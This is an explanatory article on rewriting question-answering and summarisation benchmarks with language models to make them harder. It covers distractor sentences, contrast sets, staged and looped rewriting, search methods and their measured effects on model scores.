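# Rewriting summarisation and question-answering tests with a language model to make them harder

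## What does it mean to make a reading test harder by rewriting it?

A reading test for a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) pairs an article with a task, usually to answer a question from the article or to summarise it. Many of the tests published since 2016 no longer distinguish between good models, and writing new ones by hand is slow. Some researchers therefore give an old test to a language model and tell it to make the entries harder, for example by adding a misleading sentence to the article or by wording the question so that the answer takes two steps to work out. The model that rewrites the test is called the rewriter, and the model that then takes it is called the target model.

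A lower score on the harder version can mean that the target model reads badly or that the rewriter damaged the question. Telling which requires knowing what the rewrite changed in the test item.

### The two tasks and their scoring

One unit of a test is an item. It consists of an article, a question or instruction about it, and either a gold answer (the answer that the test counts as correct) or a scoring rule. Here is an invented article, short enough to show every kind of rewrite:

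> The Oster ferry began running in 1931. A fire in April 1958 put it out of service, and it returned fourteen months later. In 1964 the council bought it from the Dunn family.

The question is "When did a fire put the Oster ferry out of service?" and the gold answer is April 1958.

Much of the usual practice in question answering goes back to Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, the paper that introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, wrote 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and marked the stretch of text that answers each one. The dataset has two scoring rules, both of which ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of responses identical to a gold answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If *p* is the share of the response's words that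 occur in the gold answer, and *r* the share of the gold answer's words that occur in the response, then

F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*).

If the gold answer is "April 1958", the response "in April 1958" has precision *p* = 2/3 and recall *r* = 1, so its F1 is 0.8. Its exact match score is zero, even though it is correct. "April 1964" is six years off and still gets an F1 of 0.5. When an item has several gold answers, the score uses the best match. The test score is the average over all items.

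People do not score 100 under these rules either. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance at 77.0 exact match and 86.8 F1, and most of the mismatches came from disagreement about where the answer begins and ends ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough"). When they checked 192 questions by hand, they disagreed with the gold answer, or found no unique answer, in 6.1% of them, so a model that rewrites such a test starts with some faulty questions.

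Other question-answering tests are multiple choice, and their score is plain accuracy: the share of items on which the model picks the correct option.

A summary has no single gold answer. "The Oster ferry opened in 1931, closed for fourteen months after a fire in 1958 and passed to the council in 1964" is a good summary, and so are many other sentences. A person or a language model therefore acts as judge and compares the summary with the article. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) breaks the judgement into a checklist of questions, such as whether the summary contains unsupported claims, alters a number, presents something uncertain as definite, or misstates which points were the important ones. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) sorts factual errors into four types, which are easy to show on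 the ferry:

- "The fire began in the engine room" is an out-of-article error, because nothing in the article confirms it.
- "A fire in 1968" is an entity error: a wrong name, number or subject.
- "The Dunn family bought the ferry from the council" is a relation error, with the right names in the wrong relationship.
- "The ferry ran without a break from 1931" is a sentence error, because it flatly contradicts the article.

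A summary that leaves out the fire makes none of the four errors, so a judge also needs questions about what a summary should cover.

### Why rewrite an old test

The plainest reason to make a reading test harder is that the old tests quickly left little room for higher scores. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best F1 on version 1.1 of SQuAD rose from 67.75 in August 2016 to above the human score of 91.22 in September 2018, and stood at 95.38 in 2020. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the top five models on each of sixty language tests, including several reading tests, still differ by more than chance. Its saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the first and fifth scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. On 29 of the tests the index was 0.7 or more, which means the gap was smaller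 than about 0.6 standard errors.

If a test is sound, Akhtar and colleagues note, scores crowded near the ceiling may simply show that models have mastered the task. But a test can also be saturated in this sense before models master it. LiveBench, a general test that its makers keep updating, had an index of 0.99 while its best models scored only about 79%. Saturation alone therefore doesn't show whether models can read, and a harder version of the same items is one way to find out.

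Models may also have seen the test before. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched large collections of web text for test material and counted an entry as contaminated when at least 80% of its 50-character strings turned up. Of 1,000 sampled SQuAD entries, 40.1% were contaminated in DCLM-baseline, a collection made for training language models. In two web crawls from early 2025 the rate was 2.7% and 33.0%, so it depends heavily on the crawl. For reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the paragraph and not the question, and SQuAD's paragraphs come from Wikipedia, so a match can be an ordinary copy of the Wikipedia text.

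Rewording is a more direct check, because a model that relies on memory should do worse when the familiar wording is gone. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested this on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. When the questions referred to their subject matter indirectly, six models' scores fell by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. Memorisation would explain the drop, but indirect questions are also harder to understand. The 100 questions were spread over six subjects, so the figures for single subjects are based on few questions.

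A model may also pass without reading much. Only one date in the ferry article stands next to "fire" and "out of service", so a program can find it by matching words. In *longhorns at DADC 2022*, Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) reported an extreme example from the question-answering model they were trying to fool. They gave it a passage about Stephen Austin, a colonist of Texas, and asked who won the Golden Globe for best actor in 1997. The model answered Stephen Austin. It had found a name, which is what a "who" question calls for, and in a short passage with few names, that is often enough to answer correctly.

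### From added sentences to contrast sets

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested the concern about word matching. They described a rewrite as a change from a paragraph, question and answer (*p*, *q*, *a*) to a new set (*p*′, *q*′, *a*′). A person must judge *a*′ to be the correct answer to *q*′ given *p*′, and the new item must stay close to the original. Their main method adds one sentence to the end of the paragraph. Rules first alter the question, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution. The rules then combine the altered question with a fake answer, "Central Park", to form the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed sentences that conflicted with the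 true answer.

Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when each system was scored on whichever added sentence hurt it most. With a sentence picked at random, the systems averaged about 47, while people went from 92.6 to 89.2. In 96.6% of the failures that Jia and Liang analysed, the system had taken its answer from the added sentence. When they retrained one system on such sentences, its score recovered from 34.8 to 70.4. It dropped back to 39.2 when they put the sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, apparently because the system had learned to skip the last sentence.

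All these items still had an answer somewhere in the paragraph, so a system could always pick the likeliest phrase. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, with 53,775 crowdworker-written questions that the paragraph does not answer. Each is on topic, and the paragraph contains a tempting phrase of the right type. On these questions, a system scores 1 if it abstains, meaning it declines to answer because the article does not settle the question, and 0 otherwise. On the whole test, the best system reached 66.3 F1 and people reached 89.5, while a system that always abstained would have got 48.9. Rajpurkar and colleagues also used rules to generate unanswerable questions, but systems scored much higher on those, so in 2018 human writers were still clearly better than rules at making such questions hard.

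*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) tested models on groups of nearly identical items whose correct answers differ because of one controlled edit, such as changing "shortest" to "longest". These groups are called contrast sets. On DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, a leading system scored 79.9 F1 on the original items and 54.2 on the edited ones. It got every item right in 39.0% of the groups. On the four datasets where the researchers tested themselves, they scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited items, so the edits did not make the items much harder for people.

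These systems are long out of date, and their scores don't show how a 2026 model would perform, but the test designs have aged better. The designs were held back by the labour they required. Gardner and colleagues made their edits by hand, which took one to three minutes each for most datasets. They thought it would be very hard to automate edits that change the answer, because in most cases this "presupposes a model that can already perform the intended task".

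*Power in Numbers* (2024) uses GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, to carry out the 2017 procedure. Given a few handwritten examples, the model wrote five distracting sentences for each SQuAD question, and a filter rejected any output that contained the correct answer. In *Benchmark Self-Evolving* (2024), language models reword the article, add noise to it, or write new questions that need more reasoning steps, and they also produce the new answer. *AutoEvoEval* (Wu and Liu, 2025) lists 22 operations on multiple-choice items, 16 of which use the language model DeepSeek-V3 to do the writing.

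The difficulty that Gardner and colleagues saw partly remains, because a rewriter that misreads the article will also write a wrong answer key. But unlike the target model, the rewriter has access to its own edit, so if it moves the fire to May 1957, it does not have to work out the new date.

### Preserving, changing and removing the answer

An answer-preserving rewrite leaves the old gold answer correct. If the rewriter adds "A flood in May 1949 put the Selby ferry out of service" to the article, the date of the Oster fire is still April 1958. An answer-changing rewrite makes a different, known answer correct. If the question becomes "When did the Oster ferry return after the fire?", the answer in the key must be changed to June 1959. An answer-removing rewrite makes the question impossible to answer from the article. If the rewriter cuts the words "in April 1958", the correct response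 is to say that the article gives no date, or to ask for one.

If a rewrite changes the correct answer, the answer key has to change too. Suppose the rewriter removes the date a question asks for, but the old key stays in place. A target model that correctly says the date is missing gets an F1 of zero, while one that remembers the original item and answers "1958" gets 0.67. The test now rewards the wrong behaviour, and the average score would not show this.

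A model that has memorised the answer "April 1958" can pass every rewrite that keeps that answer, however many distractors the rewriter adds. It fails only when the rewrite changes or removes the answer. Adding text is therefore not enough on its own when a test is being rewritten because models may have seen it.

Averaging rewrites that preserve the answer with rewrites that change it hides large differences in their effects. Wu and Liu report that their 22 operations lowered accuracy by 7.3 points on average, for models from 2025 and earlier such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Rewording the question, which preserves the answer, lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, while reversing its logic, which changes the answer, lowered it by 43.8. Some of the 43.8-point drop may come from the scoring, since a reversed question can have several correct options and a response that names only some of them gets 0.3.

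The table lists six common types of rewrite. Here, "distractor" means text that could mislead but is irrelevant to the answer, and "wrong option" means an incorrect choice in a multiple-choice question.

| Type | What it edits | Ferry example | Skill it is meant to probe | Usual effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor | Article or prompt | Add "A flood in May 1949 put the Selby ferry out of service." | Telling the sentence that answers the question from one that shares its words | Preserves it |
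| Contradiction | Article | Add "The fire that stopped the Oster ferry broke out in June 1957." | Noticing that two statements cannot both be true, and reporting it | Removes it, unless the article gives a reason to trust one statement |
| Vague wording | Question or article | "When did things change for the Oster ferry?" | Seeing that several readings are open, and asking | Removes it, unless the context leaves one reading |
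| Negation | Question or article | "Who no longer owned the ferry after 1964?" (the Dunn family) | Working out what the negative word applies to | Often changes it; can also preserve or remove it |
| Implicit question | Question | "When did the break in the Oster ferry's service begin?" | Linking the question to a passage that words things differently | Preserves it |
| Multi-step question | Question | "When did the Oster ferry return after the fire?" (June 1959) | Combining facts from the article | Changes it |

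The last column gives tendencies, so someone still has to check each item. For instance, negation produces a new answer in the ferry example, but it can also make a question unanswerable. In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues found 9 that relied on a negative word being added or removed.

One rewrite can also belong to two types. Kovatchev and colleagues wrote a question by hand for a passage about rings of dust around stars. The passage describes wide belts, with radii of over 50 AU (one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and narrow belts, with radii of 20 to 30 AU and "relatively sharp boundaries". They asked how to classify a belt of 80 to 90 AU with relatively sharp boundaries. The gold answer is "wide", but the model answered "narrow". The question combines a distractor with a comparison of numbers, so we can't tell which of the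 two the model got wrong. The team meant the sharp boundaries as a distractor, but they almost make the question contradictory. A careful reader might dispute the gold answer, since the belt has the size of one class and the edges of the other.

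## How does a language model write the harder version?

The language model doing the rewriting needs at least the original test item and an instruction. Some methods send only these, in a single request, while others try dozens of candidate sentences on a target model before keeping one.

### One prompt with constraints

For the ferry item, a prompt that asks for a distractor could read:

> Here are an article, a question about it and the correct answer. Write one sentence to go at the end of the article. It should describe a similar event and reuse words from the question, but it must concern a different ferry and a different date. Do not mention the Oster ferry or April 1958. Do not change the article or the question. With your sentence in place, "April 1958" must still be the only correct answer. Return only the sentence.

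The output might be "A fire in May 1949 put the Selby ferry out of service." Each restriction guards against a specific error. If the model were allowed to write about the Oster ferry, it might add "Another fire put the Oster ferry out of service in 1961", and the question would then have two correct answers. A short program can check for the banned words, but a human or a model has to read the text to tell whether the question still has only one correct answer.

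*From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* (2026) sets different restrictions on the rewriter for each dataset. On DROP, the rewriter rewords the question and leaves the passage unchanged. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, it may not change the options. In maths problems, it has to keep every condition and the quantity asked for.

A model may not follow the restrictions in its prompt, though. In *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) used a prompting method to make school maths problems more complex. They read 100 of the results and found an error in 34, such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer. With a single prompt, the model has to invent the complication, write it down and work out the new answer at once.

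### Staged prompting

Staged prompting splits that job into separate requests. For the ferry distractor, the stages could be:

1. **Find the fact.** From the article, question and gold answer, the rewriter picks out the sentence "A fire in April 1958 put it out of service."
2. **Plan the edit.** From that sentence it produces a plan: the same kind of event, a different ferry, a different date.
3. **Write candidates.** From the plan it writes several sentences, say "A fire in May 1949 put the Selby ferry out of service", "A fire in May 1949 put the ferry out of service" and "The Selby ferry never caught fire."
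4. **Filter.** A verifier rejects the candidate that doesn't name its ferry, because readers would take it to mean the Oster ferry. It also rejects the one about the ferry that never caught fire, which contains no date for a careless reader to pick.

If the final item is faulty, the intermediate outputs show where the fault came in. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) used prompting to produce new versions of two whole reading tests, including DROP.

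In the experiment of Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023), in *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, the stages came from earlier research on reading shortcuts. A shortcut here is a surface feature that often points to the right answer, so that a model can succeed without understanding the text. GPT-4 was the rewriter, and the older GPT-3.5 was the target model. For each item, GPT-4 went through these steps:

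- It wrote a distractor that answers a similar question with one major difference, much as Jia and Liang's rules had done in 2017.
- It wrote longer versions of the distractor. A program then placed each version at the start and at the end of the text.
- It put extra words between the answer and the nearest word that also occurs in the question. In the ferry article, "A fire in April 1958" could become "A fire that burned for two nights in April 1958".
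- It reworded the text around the answer to share less vocabulary with the question, for example "A blaze in April 1958 kept it in dock."

When a step produced several versions, Levy and colleagues kept the one that misled GPT-3.5 most. They ranked the versions from those the model answered wrongly with high confidence (most misleading) to those it answered correctly with high confidence (least misleading). They estimated confidence from the probabilities of the first three tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's response.

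They edited 300 items from SQuAD and 300 from NewsQA, a similar test on news articles, then checked every item by hand and removed 110 in which the edit had affected the answer. On the remaining SQuAD items, GPT-3.5's F1 fell from 80.5 to 44.0. GPT-4's fell from 87.4 to 69.8, so its own edits misled it too. The F1 of Google's PaLM 2, which was not used to make the items, fell from 91.5 to 76.7.

Some of GPT-4's 17.6-point drop in F1 would have happened with any editing. When GPT-4 only extended the SQuAD texts and rephrased the answer sentence, with no instructions about shortcuts, its F1 fell 8.2 points to 79.2. This control also appears to have skipped the selection by GPT-3.5, so the remaining 9.4 points can't be credited to the shortcut instructions alone.

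These models date from 2023, and rewriters have improved since. Even within that year, a newer version of GPT-4 damaged 5.5% of the items, while the previous version damaged 18.3%.

### Rewriting, verifying and trying again

A staged rewriter still works through its list once and stops. In a rewrite-and-verify loop, it learns what went wrong and tries again. Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, built such a loop for maths problems. They first called it AR-Checker and later MaSTer. One round has three steps:

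1. The rewriter receives the original question, the gold answer and the record of earlier rounds. It returns a note on what to do differently and a new version of the question.
2. The target model receives only the new version and returns an answer.
3. The verifier receives both versions, the gold answer and the target model's answer. It returns one of four verdicts.

| | Target model's answer is wrong | Target model's answer is right |
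|---|---|---|
| **Meaning has changed** | A | B |
| **Meaning is the same** | D | C |

Only a verdict of D counts as a success, and it ends the search for that question. After any other verdict, the rewriter tries again, up to a limit of 15 rewrites across five parallel conversations of three rounds each. The gold answer stays fixed, so the loop can only produce rewrites that preserve it.

One example shows all three rounds. Marie pays $50 for a chicken meal, milk, apples and some boxes of pizza at $8.50 each, and the correct number of boxes is two. The rewriter first reordered the shopping list, and the target model still answered correctly (C). The rewriter then added two bottles of water and a $2 discount, but the number of boxes was no longer a whole number, so the verifier rejected the rewrite (A). In the third version, Marie picks up three bottles of water but returns them before paying.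 The target model included the water in her bill, made further mistakes and answered five (D).

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the loop found a failing version for 64% of the questions that LLaMA-3-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, had originally answered correctly. But a model questioned up to 15 times will sometimes answer wrongly by chance. To measure this, Hou and colleagues asked two models the original questions as many times as the loop had queried them, with some randomness in the responses. For a small DeepSeek model, repetition alone produced a wrong answer on 39% of the questions, compared with 62% for the loop. For an even smaller LLaMA model, repetition produced a wrong answer on 68% and the loop on 94%.

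They also gave both models the "failing" versions five more times each, and the models answered correctly 54% and 47% of the time. So the rewrites did make the questions harder, but a single wrong answer is weak evidence that a model can't handle a given version.

For newer models, Hou and colleagues used GPT-5 as rewriter and verifier on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a large reasoning model from 2025, scored 87% on the original problems and 67% on the rewritten ones, a difference of six problems. They also tried the loop on multiple-choice questions, but not on questions about an article. For a reading test, the verifier would have to compare two versions of the article as well as two versions of the question.

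Giving the rewriter a list of 14 known ways to make a question harder did not help. The failure rate for LLaMA-3-8B was 56% with the list and 64% without it. When a rewriter gets the result of each attempt, advice about what usually works may matter less than it did for Levy and colleagues.

A loop can also repair an item without using a target model. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), five separate runs of OpenAI's o3 model judge each draft. If any run finds a problem, the loop applies o3's suggested correction and the judging starts over. The loop accepts a draft after two unanimous rounds in a row and discards it if it hasn't passed after 15 rounds. People then audit a random tenth of the accepted items.

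### Building a hard problem from parts

All these loops depend on a verifier that can judge the whole item, and judging is more difficult for harder items. *RePro* (2026) found that two earlier methods for rewriting maths problems supplied a correct answer around 90% of the time on the easiest problems and between 75% and 80% of the time on the hardest.

CHASE, a method by Patel and colleagues, avoids this by starting from an answer and then hiding it, so the rewriter never has to solve the finished problem. In the ferry case, the rewriter would start with June 1959, then write one document that dates the fire and another that gives the length of the closure.

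For their document test, GPT-4o did the writing and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini did the checking:

1. GPT-4o invents a person and a collection of documents, such as a graduate student in New York who is searching the laws on renting.
2. It writes a question for that person (how to refuse a rent increase), an answer made up of several points, and an outline that assigns the points to different documents.
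3. It writes four similar questions with answers, for instance on how to raise the rent of a sublet flat. These supply the distractors.
4. GPT-4o-mini looks at each distracting point separately. If a point is relevant to the original question, it goes.
5. GPT-4o writes the full documents. GPT-4o-mini checks that they contain every point of the answer and nothing else that would answer the question.

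A weaker model can do the checking because each check is small. To raise the difficulty further, Patel and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini attempt every finished item twice, then discarded a random half of those it got right both times.

This left 671 items, each with about 6,000 tokens of documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest of the 15 models, at 63%, and GPT-4o, which had written the test, scored 55%. When GPT-4o wrote questions from a direct prompt instead, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81% and GPT-4o scored 78%. All of these are 2024 models.

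A response fails if it misses one point or adds an irrelevant one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36%, and would have scored 49% if only missing points counted against it. Patel and colleagues read 100 items and found errors in 6. Typically, the documents contained a relevant point that the gold answer lacked, so a model that reported it would be marked wrong.

CHASE writes its documents from scratch, but the same idea works on an existing item. For maths, Patel and colleagues started with existing problems and added one step at a time. If the answer to a problem is that Jack has 4 pens, the next sentence says that Jill has three times as many, and the new question asks for Jill's number. The combined problem omits the 4. Two other models solved each new step separately, and the step was kept only if both got the expected answer. Of 100 problems in this set, 7 had errors, compared with the 34 from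 direct prompting.

### Searching for what a model gets wrong

In CHASE, an item's difficulty comes from its design. In adaptive rewriting, as in MaSTer, a language model rewrites an item repeatedly, guided by whether the target model fails. *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned this approach into a systematic search for distractors.

The questions are multiple-choice and have no accompanying article. The rewriter adds text to the question and leaves the options unchanged. A verifier model must judge that the addition does not change the answer, and the new version may be at most ten times as long as the original question. If a version fails either condition, the rewriter tries again.

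The search builds a tree, with the original question at the root. For each wrong option, the rewriter writes one sentence that makes that option look more plausible, and each sentence gives a new branch. One of their questions is "What is made of minerals?", with the options alcohol, electricity, car engines and Stonehenge. Stonehenge is the gold answer, so there are three branches. The target model answers every new version *n* = 5 times, and its success rate *r* is the share of correct answers:

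*r* = (number of correct answers) / *n*.

If *r* = 0, the version has succeeded and goes into the output. Otherwise it gets a value that decides which version the search extends next:

value = exp(*α*/*r*) × depth^(−*γ*), with *α* = 2 and *γ* = 1.

Depth is the level in the tree. A version at depth 1 with *r* = 0.5 has a value of e⁴, or about 55. A version at depth 2 with *r* = 0.25 has a value of e⁸/2, or about 1,490, so the search would extend the second version first. These rates are only illustrative, since five samples allow only multiples of 0.2. The formula puts far more weight on failure than on depth. Going from two correct answers in five to one multiplies the value by about 148, while going from depth 1 to depth 2 only halves it.

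Three rules stop the search early. If more than three branches from the same version reach *r* = 0, the search keeps three and moves on. It drops a version if the target model gets every branch right every time, and drops a branch if the lowest success rate keeps rising from one level to the next.

Guiding the search by *r* helped less than the formula might suggest. The target model failed on 59% of the questions when the search used the full value of *r*, and on 53% when the success rate was left out. Most of the effect seems to come from trying many sentences.

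In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini both rewrote the questions and served as the target model. The 1,200 questions came from four datasets: MMLU, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), OpenbookQA (elementary science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then answered the rewritten questions. Their accuracy fell by an average of about 45 percentage points overall, 58 on CommonsenseQA and 29 on TruthfulQA.

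On a smaller sample, Huang and colleagues compared the search with simpler methods. The seven models averaged 84% on the original questions, 77% after a single prompt added distracting text, and 32% after the search.

Part of GPT-4o-mini's fall comes from selection, because the search kept only versions that this model had failed five times out of five. Any test made of failures has to correct for this bias. The other six models are better evidence. GPT-4o fell from 89% to 28% on CommonsenseQA, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 87% to 35%. Selection could also simply explain why GPT-4o-mini scored lower on items from its own search (18.5%) than on items from GPT-4o's (23.5%), a gap that Huang and colleagues take as a sign that a model can identify its own weaknesses.

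Questions broken by the rewriting explain only a little of the result. Student reviewers judged that the answer had stayed the same in 91% to 99% of the rewritten questions, depending on the dataset. But some of the added sentences affect the answer. The published version of the minerals question begins with a statement that many complex machines rely on minerals for their components. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer from Stonehenge to car engines on this version, and a careful person might at least hesitate over it.

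Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details changed their accuracy by less than three percentage points in either direction. Training the small model Phi-3.5-mini on pairs of right and wrong answers to questions with such details worked much better, raising its accuracy from 20% to 68% on questions outside the training data.

### Cost, control and dependence on a target model

| Method | Model calls per item | Control over the edit | Dependence on one target model |
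|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 1 | The prompt names the edit, but nothing enforces the restrictions | None |
| Staged prompting | A handful, more with several candidates | High, since people can inspect every stage | None, unless a target model picks the candidates |
| Rewrite-and-verify loop | Up to 45 in MaSTer (15 attempts, 3 calls each) | Low in MaSTer, where the rewriter chooses the edit | High in MaSTer, none if the loop only repairs |
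| Building from parts | Many, most of them short checks | High, since the answer comes first | Low in CHASE, where one model's results remove some easy items |
| Search | At least 7 for every candidate sentence | The type of edit is fixed, but the target model's failures select the wording | High |

Rewriting the tests is inexpensive. Huang and colleagues paid less than one cent for each successful rewrite, and Patel and colleagues paid about $100 for their document test, or 15 cents per item. Developing the method costs more. Patel and colleagues estimate that their other experiments cost over $1,000.

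Dependence on a target model matters more when the test is used to compare models, because an item that one model fails may be easy for another. Hou and colleagues took the questions each model had failed and tested the other models on them. LLaMA-3-8B failed 40% of the questions that the small DeepSeek model had failed, and the much weaker LLaMA-3.2-1B failed 73%. The DeepSeek model failed only 18% of the questions that LLaMA-3.2-1B had failed, so a test aimed at a weak model may be of little use for assessing a strong one.

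Several methods from 2026 use a group of models instead. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), a panel of models attempts each version of a problem. A model then identifies the wording that the successful panel members relied on and recommends the one edit most likely to make them all fail. It flags the edit if it might help a model that has already failed. It must also flag any supposed shortcut that is actually the core of the task, because rewording can't remove it.

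Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, train the rewriter itself. They gave 2,000 maths questions to 35 models and estimated an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *d* for each question, using a standard formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *d*))).

They used these estimates to train a program to predict which of two questions is harder. They then rewarded the rewriter for questions that the program ranked as harder than the original and that GPT-5-mini judged correct. On two rewritten mathematics competitions, the scores of 26 models fell by about 22% on average, and GPT-5 was among those that did worse. Nobody has yet shown that a rewriter trained this way works for questions about an article.

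A test maker may also want medium-difficulty items to fill a gap between the easy and very hard ones. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) puts a target difficulty from 0 to 10 in the prompt, along with existing items just above and just below that target. The rewriter produces several versions, and the method keeps the valid one whose measured difficulty is closest to the target.

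## What does added distracting text test, and how much does it lower scores?

A distractor tests whether the model can pick out the text that answers the question and ignore the rest. Suppose the rewriter adds a second fire at the end of the ferry article:

> A fire in 1961 put the Selby ferry out of service.

The answer to "When did a fire put the Oster ferry out of service?" is still April 1958, but the model now has to use the ferry's name to choose between two dates.

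The item remains valid only because the question contains that name. "When did the fire happen?" would have been clear with the original article, but the added sentence would make 1961 as good an answer as April 1958. The item would then be invalid, even though the rewriter changed neither the question nor the gold answer.

### Kinds of distractor

Distractors range from text that no careful reader would connect with the question to text that nearly answers it:

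- **Random text** has a different subject, such as a paragraph about religion in Thailand.
- **Same-topic text** shares the subject but offers no candidate answer: "The Oster ferry mostly carried farm workers and their bicycles."
- **A near-answer** gives the right type of answer for another entity, as the Selby sentence does.

Same-topic text and near-answers both count as hard distractors. Much of the research on them concerns systems that search for documents and pass the results to a language model, because searches often return on-topic passages that don't contain the answer.

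The phrasing of a wrong answer matters too. For *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of misleading passage. One kind covers a related topic, such as the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son when the question is about Lincoln. The other three present a wrong answer as hypothetical, deny it or hedge it. For the ferry, these could be "In a local novel, the Oster ferry burns in 1961", "It is a common mistake to date the Oster fire to 1961" and "The Oster fire may have happened in 1961." These are riskier for a test maker than the Selby sentence because they concern the right ferry, and the hedged one nearly contradicts the article.

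### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Amiraz and colleagues also put a number on how misleading a passage is. They give a model the question *q* and one irrelevant passage *p*, without the text that contains the answer. The prompt tells the model to output NO-RESPONSE if the passage doesn't answer the question. The distracting effect is the probability that the model outputs something else:

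DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*).

If a model that sees only the Selby sentence declines to answer with probability 0.3, the sentence has a distracting effect of 0.7. Ranking many candidate sentences this way takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write out an answer.

A model that remembers the answer may give it despite the instruction, and the passage then gets a high value even though the answer came from the model's memory. Amiraz and colleagues therefore interpret the measure as a ranking of passages for the same question. But they also use fixed cut-offs across questions, calling a passage hard if its value is above 0.8 and weak if it is below 0.2.

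To see whether the measure predicts errors when the answer is available, they put the correct passage back and added one distracting passage. They tested seven models from 2024 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. With the correct passage alone, the models scored between 78.5% and 84.1%. A weak distractor lowered scores by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and a hard one by 5.9 to 11.5. The score of the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, fell the least with hard distractors, from 81.1% to 75.2%.

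Amiraz and colleagues conclude that the distracting effect depends mostly on the passage and little on the model, but the rank correlations between pairs of models, which range from 0.47 to 0.76, support a weaker claim. In one of their examples, the question is which film featured the song "On the Road Again", and the distractor mentions a popular but mistaken belief that it was *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The distracting effect was at least 0.97 for three small models (about 3 billion parameters each), 0.31 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. As with Hou and colleagues' maths questions, text that makes a small model fail may have no effect on a large one.

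For Llama 3.1 8B, the most distracting passage came from a search engine with a second ranking step on 52% of the questions, counting ties. The four kinds of text that a prompt can request from a rewriter came top less often: denied wrong answers on 27%, hedged ones on 24%, hypothetical ones on 19% and text on a related topic on 12%.

### NoisyBench

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added distracting text to 11 existing datasets and called the result NoisyBench. Only three of the datasets (SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique) are ordinary reading tests, which ask questions about documents. Of the others, three test logic, mathematics and science, three are multiple-choice tests of a model's values and biases, and two simulate customer service with software tools.

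Each of the 2,766 items appears in four settings: with no added text, with 100 random documents, with 20 random chatbot conversations, and with a hard distractor. The added text comes before the question and is usually longer than 12,000 tokens.

For the three document datasets, the hard distractors are misleading passages that came with the data. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the others. Its instructions were to write a long document that fits the problem's topic and style, with a suggestion to echo surface details and typical mistakes. The document must keep the original answer "exactly the same" and must not make a different answer correct.

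The models date from 2025. The first four columns of numbers are the averages that Lee and colleagues report. The last two give the drop in score from no added text to hard distractors, one using their average and the other using a plain average of the same 11 scores.

| Model | No added text | Random documents | Random chats | Hard distractors | Fall, reported average | Fall, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
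| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 | 38% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 | 35% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 | 34% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 | 30% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 | 44% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 | 81% | 45% |

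The two falls differ because the reported averages are harmonic means (11 divided by the sum of 1/score over the 11 datasets), which one very low score can pull down sharply. With hard distractors, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 0.8 on one of the customer service datasets, and that score accounts for 72% of the sum. Without that dataset, its harmonic mean would be 20.3 instead of 6.3. The drop of "up to 80%" in the paper's abstract therefore comes mostly from the averaging method. Falls of 45% for the weakest model and 29% for Gemini 2.5 Pro are still large.

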